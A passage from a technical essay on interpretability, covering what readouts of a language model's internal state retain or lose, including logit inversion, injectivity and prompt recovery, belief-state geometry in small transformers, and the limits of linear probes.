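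The null space has at least d − k dimensions, and more if some of the k values can be computed from the others. If someone reads ten numbers from Qwen2-0.5B's 896-dimensional state with a linear map, the state can move in at least 886 dimensions without changing any of them. With a nonlinear readout, the sets of states that produce the same values can be curved, but a continuous readout can't eliminate them, because no continuous map gives every point of a d-dimensional space its own value in fewer than d dimensions.

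A projection with a nonzero null space maps different points to the same value, but a network may use so few points that no two of them share a value. If a and b can each only be 0 or 1, then 2a + b is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value identifies one state. The null space is still a line, so (1, 0) and (0, 2) both give 2, but (0, 2) never occurs.

### Four clusters and two questions

Suppose a network's activations fall into four equally common clusters, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each cluster is labelled by whether its two coordinates have the same sign. An observer may want to know the label or the exact cluster, and a readout can be good for identifying one but useless for the other.

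Information theory measures this in bits. Naming one of four equally likely clusters takes two bits, and giving the label takes one. The mutual information between a readout and an answer is how much knowing the readout reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. The table gives each readout's value at the four clusters, treated as single points, and its mutual information with each answer.

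| Readout | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Bits about the label | Bits about the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x + y | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x × y | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x + y | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Either coordinate alone mixes the labels completely. The sum x + y determines the label, because its absolute value is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't. But the best single threshold on the sum gets only three of the four clusters right, because the clusters with matching signs lie at opposite ends. The sum also gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the same value, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

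The readout 2x + y preserves which cluster a state belongs to, but only because the clusters are points. Neighbouring clusters are 2 apart in the plane but only 0.89 apart along the direction the readout measures. If the clusters were widened, they would overlap in the readout long before they overlapped in the plane.

Once a readout has dropped something, no later calculation on the readout can bring it back. This is the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write as

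I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, X is the data, Y is the answer, and t is any function. An observer who recorded only x has zero bits about the label, and the largest computer in the world can't turn that into one. But the inequality applies only if the later step has nothing except the readout to work with. A transformer's later positions also have the cache, so the inequality doesn't limit them to what the chosen word contains.

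### When a readout is enough for a question

Statisticians call a readout a sufficient statistic for a question if knowing its value makes the rest of the data unnecessary for answering that question. For example, the number of heads in ten coin tosses is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, provided that the tosses are independent and the bias stays the same. It is not sufficient for finding out whether someone swapped the coin halfway through, because that depends on the order of the tosses. In the four-cluster example, the product x × y is sufficient for the label but not for the cluster.

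A language model's logits are sufficient for predicting the next token, because they alone determine its probabilities. They are not generally sufficient for later tokens, which also depend on the cache. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes a readout that is sufficient for later tokens too. The readout is one row of a table that has a row for every possible prompt and a group of columns for every possible continuation. Each group holds the model's logits for the next token after that prompt and continuation. A row therefore contains everything needed to sample text from its prompt, up to the length of the continuations in the table.

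Such a row is far too long to write down, but a short summary may approximate it well. Golowich and colleagues computed parts of the table for several models, using up to 10,000 prompts, 10,000 continuations, and the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. A few hundred numbers per prompt reproduced these logits fairly accurately. The researchers could also generate text for a prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated, nonsensical prompts in fixed proportions.

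This is good evidence that a compact readout can contain nearly all the information needed to predict a model's future text. A belief state, which is a predictor's probabilities for the hidden states of the process that generates its data, is a summary of the same kind. But the error shrinks gradually as the summary grows, following a power law, and it did not vanish at any size. The error is also an average, so a summary with a low error could still be badly wrong about a rare continuation, such as a dangerous answer.

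### From logits to a chosen word

A language model's own readout first maps the state to a longer vector. In Qwen2-0.5B, 896 numbers become 151,936 logits. Softmax then discards only a constant added to every logit, since adding one leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Anyone who has the probabilities and the word columns can therefore recover the state. Take a state of two numbers, (a, b), and three words with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The state (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and −3. Subtracting the logarithm of the third probability from the logarithms of the other two gives 5 and 4. These differences equal 2a + b and a + 2b, and the only solution is a = 2 and b = 1.

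*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a model with D dimensions, the probabilities of D + 1 tokens are enough to recover the final state, as long as subtracting one token's word column from each of the other D gives linearly independent vectors. For Qwen2-0.5B, that is 897 tokens. An observer who doesn't know the word columns can still recover the state up to an unknown linear transformation. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used about 100 extra tokens because some columns were almost redundant. The recovered state has already been through the last rescaling, which removes most of the information about the state's length.

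The logits are so redundant because they are all computed from the same D numbers. *Lost in Backpropagation*, a 2026 paper, notes that a table of log-probabilities has a rank of at most D + 1, however many prompts it covers. This limits which sets of probabilities a model can produce, but in theory it doesn't affect a model that always picks the most probable word.

The big loss of information comes when the program chooses a single word, which conveys at most 17.2 bits whatever the state contained. In the three-word example, (2, 1), (5, 1) and (0.5, 0.2) all give the first word if the program picks the most probable one.

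Random sampling can lose even more. Suppose a model is equally likely to be in one of two states. In the first, the probabilities of "quiet" and "loud" are 60 and 40 per cent, and in the second they are 40 and 60. Always taking the more likely word would reveal the state, which is one bit of information. One sampled word provides only about 0.03 bits, because both words are fairly likely in either state. A thousand samples from the same state would give a good estimate of the probabilities and almost certainly identify the state.

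### Can two prompts lead to the same state?

A critic could reply that a full transcript loses no information. The weights and the exact input determine every activation, so anyone who has both can recompute the entire state. In Shannon's terms, the state adds zero bits to the weights and the input.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the function from prompts to final states at the last position is almost surely injective. This means that different prompts lead to different states, so the state also determines the prompt.

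Nikolaou and colleagues' proof treats the state as a function of the weights. If a network had one weight w, and its state were w² for one prompt and 3w − 2 for another, the states would coincide only if w were exactly 1 or 2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either value. Real transformers have many more weights, but if their components are smooth enough, the states for any two prompts coincide either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. It then shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't map a set of starting weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

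They also looked for collisions in real models by comparing the states for every pair of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. No two states were closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches how to extend the proof from final states to next-token probabilities. If the extension holds, a single list of these probabilities identifies the entire prompt.

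### What injectivity leaves open

The theorem assumes that the network calculates with infinitely precise numbers, but Qwen2-0.5B stores its final state in 14,336 bits, which allow at most 2^14,336 different states. There are more possible prompts of 850 tokens than that, so some of them must share a final state. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. Most of those 850-token prompts are gibberish, but ordinary-looking sequences can also have final states too close to tell apart. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if two sequences differ only in that one repeats the last token, their final states move closer together as the sequences grow, until the computer can no longer represent the difference.

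von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how much precision matters in Llama 3 and Qwen models. There were no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the activations to 8 bits, but a few appeared at 4 bits. The prompts that were hardest to separate also became harder to separate in longer contexts. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions with 4-bit numbers, but they rounded the weights, which changes the network without forcing its activations onto a coarse grid.

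Injectivity is also a weaker property than it sounds. If a finite set of prompts all produce different states, then one random weighting of the 896 numbers in each state almost surely gives a different sum for every prompt. By that standard, a single number would be a lossless readout of the state. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That is correct in exact arithmetic, but injectivity is little evidence that anyone could find the information.

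It also doesn't conflict with activation plateaus. The earlier rule, in which every layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³, never maps two different values between 0 and 1 to the same value. But after five layers, starting values of 0.1 and 0.2 are only about a billionth apart, and a small amount of noise would erase the difference.

In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested how noise affects a program that reconstructs text from GPT-2's states. The program recovered 94 per cent of short passages exactly from clean states, and none after he added one carefully designed kind of noise. But none of 1,536 noise settings gave both moderate privacy and moderately good predictions. In these models, it seems hard to obscure what identifies a prompt without also obscuring what the network needs to continue it.

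### Information that an observer can use

Xu and colleagues propose a measure that depends on what the observer is able to do. It starts from a set V of allowed prediction methods, such as all linear probes. For each method, one calculates the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct answer, which is a penalty measured in bits. If H_V(Y | X) is the smallest penalty that any method in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the smallest without X, then the usable information is

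I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

The four clusters show how restricting V reduces usable information. An observer who can't see the state does best by giving each label a probability of 50 per cent, for an average log loss of one bit. A logistic probe, which applies a smooth S-shaped function to a weighted sum of x and y, can't do any better. Any weights that improve its prediction at (1, 1) do at least as much harm elsewhere, so the best weights are zero and the usable information is 0 bits. An observer who can put one threshold on x + y and assign a probability to each side gets 0.31 bits. One who can multiply the coordinates gets the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information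 but low usable information.

Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Replacing (x, y) with x × y raises the logistic probe's usable information from 0 bits to 1, although the product contains less information about the state. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but people can learn the plans only from the plain text. Similarly, a network's layers can make some information about the prompt much easier to read, even though they can't add any.

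A transcript and the weights can together determine a network's state even if people who read only the transcript miss most of it. Working out the state takes billions of multiplications, which a reader can't do in their head. Someone who runs the network has the state itself and no longer depends on the transcript.

Recovering a prompt from a state is harder than computing the state from the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the difficulty to computing the one correct prompt efficiently. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the state recorded at the first position, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. A 20-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary takes at most about a million trials. In their tests, SipIt recovered every token of 100 such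 prompts, in 28 seconds on average.

But SipIt needs the states at all 20 positions, not just one as Bell's summary suggests. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone by trying every possible prompt would take about 10⁹⁴ trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a way to invert it in practice.

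Hu and colleagues give an example of information that is present but hard to extract. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it write 10,000 replies made up of number sequences. In theory, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no other instruction makes the numbers as probable as the true one. Yet each of seven existing methods for finding such an instruction failed to identify the animal in 20 attempts. Their own method identified it in 18 of 20, and an earlier related method in 17. Both search for artificial input vectors that make the numbers probable, then have the model put those vectors into words. Someone who had tried only the first seven methods could have concluded that the numbers contained no information about the animal.

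Usable information is always defined relative to a particular question. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid choosing a question by measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data in general. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules and the training procedure determine what it learns, so by the classical measures its weights contain almost no new information. But nobody could have played at its level from reading the rules alone. Similarly, a language model's weights and input determine its state, but having them does not by itself make the information in that state usable.

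### Random projections that preserve distances

A much smaller readout can still preserve the distances between states. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that this is possible for any finite set of points. In one version of their result, a projection of n points onto k randomly chosen dimensions, suitably rescaled, preserves every squared distance to within a fraction ε, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, if

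k ≥ 6 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

This works because a random projection shortens nearly all vectors by about the same factor. According to Bell, projecting from d dimensions to k keeps, on average, a fraction k/d of a vector's squared length. Individual vectors deviate less from this average as k increases.

For 1,000 states and an error of up to 50 per cent, 498 dimensions are enough, whether the states have 896 dimensions or 8,192. A million states need only about twice as many, because the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Reducing the error has a much larger effect. For the same 1,000 states and an error of up to 10 per cent, the formula gives 8,882 dimensions, about ten times as many as Qwen2-0.5B has.

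The guarantee covers only distances within a finite set of points, under a projection chosen without looking at them. It doesn't cover a readout of one number, or one designed for a particular purpose. A network's predictions may also depend on something other than distances. Bell took activations from the middle layer of ten models and kept only the 128 directions in which small changes seemed to affect predictions most. The typical distance between a state and its nearest neighbour shrank about as much as it would have under a random projection. But when he put the projected activations back into three of the larger models, their next-token predictions became much worse.

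Removing the same 128 directions barely affected those predictions. The comparison is uneven, because in a model such as Mistral 7B one projection keeps 128 dimensions and the other keeps 3,968. Bell also estimated the directions for the larger models from only 200 examples, and they changed when he used a different half of the data. Still, the first result shows that a projection can keep states distinguishable but lose information the network needs to continue from them.

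### Repeated readouts of a changing state

A later readout may reveal information that an earlier one missed. Suppose an object's state consists of its position and velocity, and an observer sees only the position. A single reading of 3 metres gives no information about the velocity. If the velocity is constant and a reading one second later is 5 metres, the velocity must be 2 metres per second. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the second reading is a new measurement of the object, taken after the velocity has affected the position.

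Control engineers call such a system observable. If the state starts at x, a matrix A updates it at each step, and a matrix C gives the readout, the observer sees Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. When x has d numbers, these readings determine it if and only if the stacked matrices C, CA, …, CAᵈ⁻¹ have rank d, which means that no nonzero x makes every reading zero. The condition holds for position readings, but an observer who sees only the velocity reads 2 at every step and cannot work out where the object is.

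Floris Takens proved a similar theorem for nonlinear systems in 1981. If a system's states lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions, then 2m + 1 successive readings of almost any single number that depends smoothly on the state are enough to identify the state. The theorem requires that the system follow a fixed, smooth and reversible rule without outside influence, and that the readings contain no noise. Text generation meets few of these conditions. Word choices change in jumps, sampling adds randomness, and the cache grows at every step. Takens' theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a long enough text will reveal a model's state.

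In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) ask whether language models are observable. They treat the model as a system whose memory is a window of recent tokens. Once the model has written enough to fill the window, the window contains only text the observer has seen, so an observer who also has the weights can reconstruct the state. Before then, if the prompt is hidden from the observer, several sequences of internal states may produce the same visible output. Current models have very long windows, so a hidden prompt could remain in the window for an entire conversation.

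Repeated readouts help in practice if they contain more than the chosen words. Nazir and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct hidden prompts from the next-token probabilities a model produces as it writes its answer. The program exactly recovered 24 per cent of the prompts given to Llama 2 Chat using the probabilities for one token, about 40 per cent using 16 tokens, and 51 per cent using 64. Llama always took the most probable word, so the prompt determined all the later probabilities. If Hu and colleagues are right that the first token's probabilities are enough to identify the prompt, the later ones added no information in Shannon's sense, but they made the prompt much easier to recover.

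## What does a next-word prediction leave out?

Nobody knows exactly what information an ideal predictor of real text would need to retain, so it is hard to say what a language model's next-word probabilities leave out. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks on sequences from a process they designed. For any sequence, they can then calculate the information an ideal predictor would need to retain and look for it in the network's activations.

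### Three beliefs with the same next symbol

The designed process is usually a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the zero-one-random process as a simple example. The process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats, so it might produce 010011011. Its three hidden states are the positions in this cycle. An observer who knows the rule but not the starting position starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, which the observer updates after each new symbol.

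Suppose the first symbol is 1. It was either the fixed 1, which is always 1, or the random bit, which is 1 half the time. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, with a probability of 2/3. Now suppose the next symbol is 0. Either it was a random bit that followed the fixed 1, with a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or it was the fixed 0 that followed a random 1, with a probability of 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. After "10", the process is therefore equally likely to be about to emit the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The general rule is

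η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Here η is the list of probabilities before the symbol x, η′ is the list after it, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state.

| Symbols seen | Belief (fixed 0, fixed 1, random bit comes next) | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
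| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A perfect predictor gives the next symbol the same probabilities in all three cases, although its probabilities for later symbols differ. After "01", the process's exact position is certain, but the next symbol is the random one. No calculation on the next-symbol probabilities alone can distinguish these cases. Across the process's seven possible belief states, the probability that the next symbol is 0 takes only five values.

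The theory behind this example, computational mechanics, groups pasts together if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* describes these groups, called causal states, as "minimal sufficient statistics for prediction" (2026). Merging two causal states loses information about the future, and splitting one adds none. Some causal states give the same probabilities for the next symbol, so those probabilities alone can't distinguish them, even though their longer futures differ.

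This is compatible with the result that a transformer's next-token probabilities may identify its entire prompt, because that result is about real networks, whose predictions are slightly imperfect. A trained network might give a probability of 0.5001 in one case and 0.4998 in another. The difference is a prediction error that a perfect predictor would not make.

### Finding beliefs in a transformer

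To test whether a transformer tracks beliefs, Shai and colleagues used a harder process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

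The observer of Mess3 never becomes certain. After an A, the process has an 85 per cent chance of being in the A state. Another A raises this to 97 per cent, but if a B follows instead, the probabilities become 36 per cent for the A state, 59 per cent for the B state and 5 per cent for the C state. Since the three probabilities add up to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The infinitely many possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

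Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter. They never showed it the hidden states or the correct beliefs. After training, they calculated the correct belief for every input and used linear regression to find the best map

b ≈ Wa + c

from the final activation a to the belief b. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely.

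A regression from 64 numbers might produce a desired shape by accident, so the researchers ran several checks. Earlier in training, the fractal was less distinct and the fit was worse. A regression fitted to only 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers kept the fractal but randomly reassigned its points to inputs, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle, as expected when activations carry no information about their assigned points.

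These checks show that the network's activations contain the beliefs in linear form. But Mess3 can't show that the network retains more than it needs to predict the next letter, because Mess3's next-letter probabilities already determine the belief. A network that predicts the next letter well must therefore encode the belief in its final activation, though not necessarily in a form that a linear map can read.

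### What the last layer drops

One test case is the random-random-XOR process, which emits two random bits, then a 0 if they were equal or a 1 if they differed, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows the position in the cycle and has just seen the first random bit. The next two symbols will be 00 or 11 if that bit was 0, and 01 or 10 if it was 1. In both cases each of the next two symbols, taken alone, is 0 with probability 1/2, so the first bit affects only which pairs are possible.

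The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief states well with a linear map from the final layer or any other single layer, but they could when they combined the activations from all layers at the same position. Distances between the recovered belief states matched distances between the correct ones (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31).

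The gap between 0.95 and 0.31 arises partly because the regression was fitted to the correct beliefs. The success of the fit is the real evidence, because a regression could not have recovered these beliefs from a network that had merged them. But combining the layers gives the regression at least 256 numbers to fit with, while a window of ten binary symbols allows at most 2,046 different inputs. The held-out and shuffling checks that Shai and colleagues describe for Mess3 would therefore be even more useful here.

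If the result holds, the last layer is itself a lossy readout of the network. It can lose information because the final vector only has to provide next-symbol probabilities, while later positions use the cache. An auditor who examines only the final activation could therefore miss distinctions that affect later output.

Layers can also hold different versions of the same belief. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. Exact updating works through the symbols in order, but attention handles all of them at once. In these networks, attention added a separate correction for each earlier symbol, and the corrections shrank by a constant factor with each step back. In one version the factor was 0.55, so a symbol five steps back counted for about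 5 per cent as much as the latest one. This produced a fractal that differed from the correct belief geometry, and the feedforward block then turned it into a close approximation.

### Does predicting the next word require a belief state?

Shai and colleagues argue that a network has to retain distinctions that don't affect the next symbol because they may affect a later one. This is convincing for a recurrent network, which has only its current state. But a transformer can go back to the earlier symbols. It could predict the zero-one-random process as accurately as possible by recomputing the position in the cycle at every step and passing only the next-symbol probabilities to its last layer.

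*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can predict the next token perfectly without having a belief state in the vector it predicts from. The paper defines a belief state more broadly, as any vector that contains enough information to generate the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. Training a network to predict several future tokens at once doesn't guarantee a belief state either, because separate probabilities for each token can leave out how the tokens depend on one another, as in the XOR process.

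Transformers aren't guaranteed to represent belief states linearly, either. Shai and colleagues mention one with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR process perfectly but doesn't represent its belief states linearly. The linear representation found in trained networks is therefore an experimental result, and it might not hold for other data or training methods.

Changing the training objective can make belief states more likely. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) also train the network so that its next final activation can be predicted from its current one and the next token. They prove that if a network learns both this and next-token prediction perfectly, its final activation must be a belief state in the broader sense. Standard language models aren't trained this way, so we can't assume that their final activation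 summarises everything they will use later.

Good next-token predictions can also hide the opposite problem, that a network has not learned distinctions it needs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions. Two positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills in one of them.

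Vafa and colleagues found a realistic case in transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and probes suggested that their activations encoded the taxi's location. The researchers then tested longer continuations. Two routes to the same junction should allow the same onward routes, and routes to different junctions should allow different ones. The models often failed these tests, and their output implied a street map with streets that could not physically exist. Their route planning also broke down when the researchers added detours, so checking single turns had missed errors that affected behaviour.

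### Beliefs that vary continuously

The zero-one-random process fits the idea of discrete regions well, because a perfect predictor needs only seven states. Mess3 fits it less well, because a perfect predictor needs infinitely many beliefs, which give different next-letter probabilities. A network that rounded them to a few typical beliefs would predict less accurately.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, studied processes even further from a discrete picture. One of them, the Bloch Walk, has only four symbols, but a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many hidden states to generate it. Yet two continuous numbers are enough to summarise any past, and the possible summaries lie in a disc. The formula for updating them comes from quantum physics, although the networks run on ordinary computers.

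Transformers and recurrent networks trained on the Bloch Walk learned this disc. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between the corresponding points recovered from the activations. Across this and two other processes, the R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. For an approximation of the Bloch Walk with a finite number of hidden states, it was 0.42 to 0.56. Untrained networks also fitted the disc poorly, so the architecture alone does not explain the result.

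This is strong evidence against the claim that networks always divide their state space into discrete regions. The same kind of training can produce a few separate points or a continuous surface, depending on the data. But these regressions show only where the activations lie, so a network with a continuous surface could still have plateaus. Natural language probably contains both kinds of structure, since a text may be in one of a few languages but can be formal to any degree.

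### How far this reaches language models

Real text has far too many hidden states for a network to give each its own dimension. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer can instead represent separate beliefs about different parts of the process that generates its data. The researchers ran five small processes side by side and gave each of the 432 combinations of their symbols its own token. Nothing in the training data indicated there were five processes. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135 to capture the same share.

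Separate beliefs about each process are enough only if the processes are independent once the observer has seen the token. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones, so separate beliefs lost information useful for prediction. The networks still started with about ten dimensions. With 20 per cent of tokens replaced, they stayed near ten, and with more noise they gradually used more dimensions to recover some of the lost information. So even a network's full state can omit information that an ideal predictor would have.

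Researchers have tested actual language models by putting artificial sequences into the prompt. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear map can recover beliefs about a three-state process from a pretrained model's activations, including a noisy version of the fractal. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 lists of random numbers with an average of 300, then switched the average to 700. The average of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A single predicted number would not show whether the model was confident or still adjusting. The activations for different averages lay on a smooth curve, which also favours a continuous description, but only for numbers.

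*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents and steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. He then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on these documents alone. A linear map from its activations identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the ring and the steered model's probabilities.

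Most of this success doesn't require knowledge of the ring. The map predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. That transformer could recognise the current direction from recent words but had no ring to learn. The difference of 0.08 is modest, but it disappeared, as expected, in the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring doesn't help. In that same part, the average activations for the eight directions formed a partial ring, and the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring.

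The text used to train commercial models has no known hidden variable built into it, so researchers have to guess what to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity forms a triangle or its equivalent with more corners, and found 13 candidates. If the position in such a shape represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five candidates passed this test near the corners or in the interior, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

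Levinson calls these findings preliminary. The interior is more informative to test because beliefs there are real mixtures of possibilities. Four candidates passed in the interior, but Levinson could not label enough of their corners reliably to test them by steering. The only candidate supported by both prediction and steering seems to represent whether a text is in the first, second or third person. It passed near the corners but failed in the interior, so it may distinguish the three cases without representing uncertainty between them.

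## What do probes recover, and what do they miss?

The linear maps that recovered beliefs from activations are probes, and much other evidence about what language models represent also comes from probes. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, miss information that the network does use, or work only on text similar to its training data.

### How a probe turns a state into a score

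To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, run the model on them, and record the activations at one layer. The probe computes a score s = w · x + b for each activation x and turns it into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

so a score of 0 means 50 per cent and a score of 2 means 88 per cent. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a text of many tokens, the simplest method averages the scores at all positions, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Whoever uses the probe also has to choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare.

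A linear probe outputs one number, but it has a weight for every dimension of the state. With 896 dimensions and 500 training texts, it can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on texts that were not used to train it.

### Information that the network does not use

Even on unseen text, a probe's good score can come from what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always be labelled a verb. ELMo can't have represented these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising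 each word and memorising its label.

A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 per cent of the real labels right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

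*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the context, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is only to memorise each word's label. The control therefore shows how much a probe could memorise, but not how much of its accuracy on the real task comes from memorising.

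Comparing accuracies can't show whether the network uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT, an early Google model that predicts words from the text around them, and measured how its predictions changed. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the edited final state. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

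The table gives accuracies in per cent. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
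| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can easily read where phrases start, but deleting this information did no harm. Deleting information about the 45 parts of speech greatly reduced accuracy, partly because it removed 585 of the state's 768 dimensions. Accuracy returned to 93 per cent when the researchers supplied the correct part of speech and retrained the output step, so the missing information was the main cause of the drop.

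These figures are for words that BERT could see. When the words were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent. Elazar and colleagues also point out that earlier layers may use a property that the last step no longer needs. Their method deletes only information that a linear probe can read.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, using a probe that detects true statements. The features that the probe weighted most and the features that most affected the model's answers overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features from both groups at once changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that were important only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and deleting random features changed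 1 per cent.

### Detecting a property and changing it

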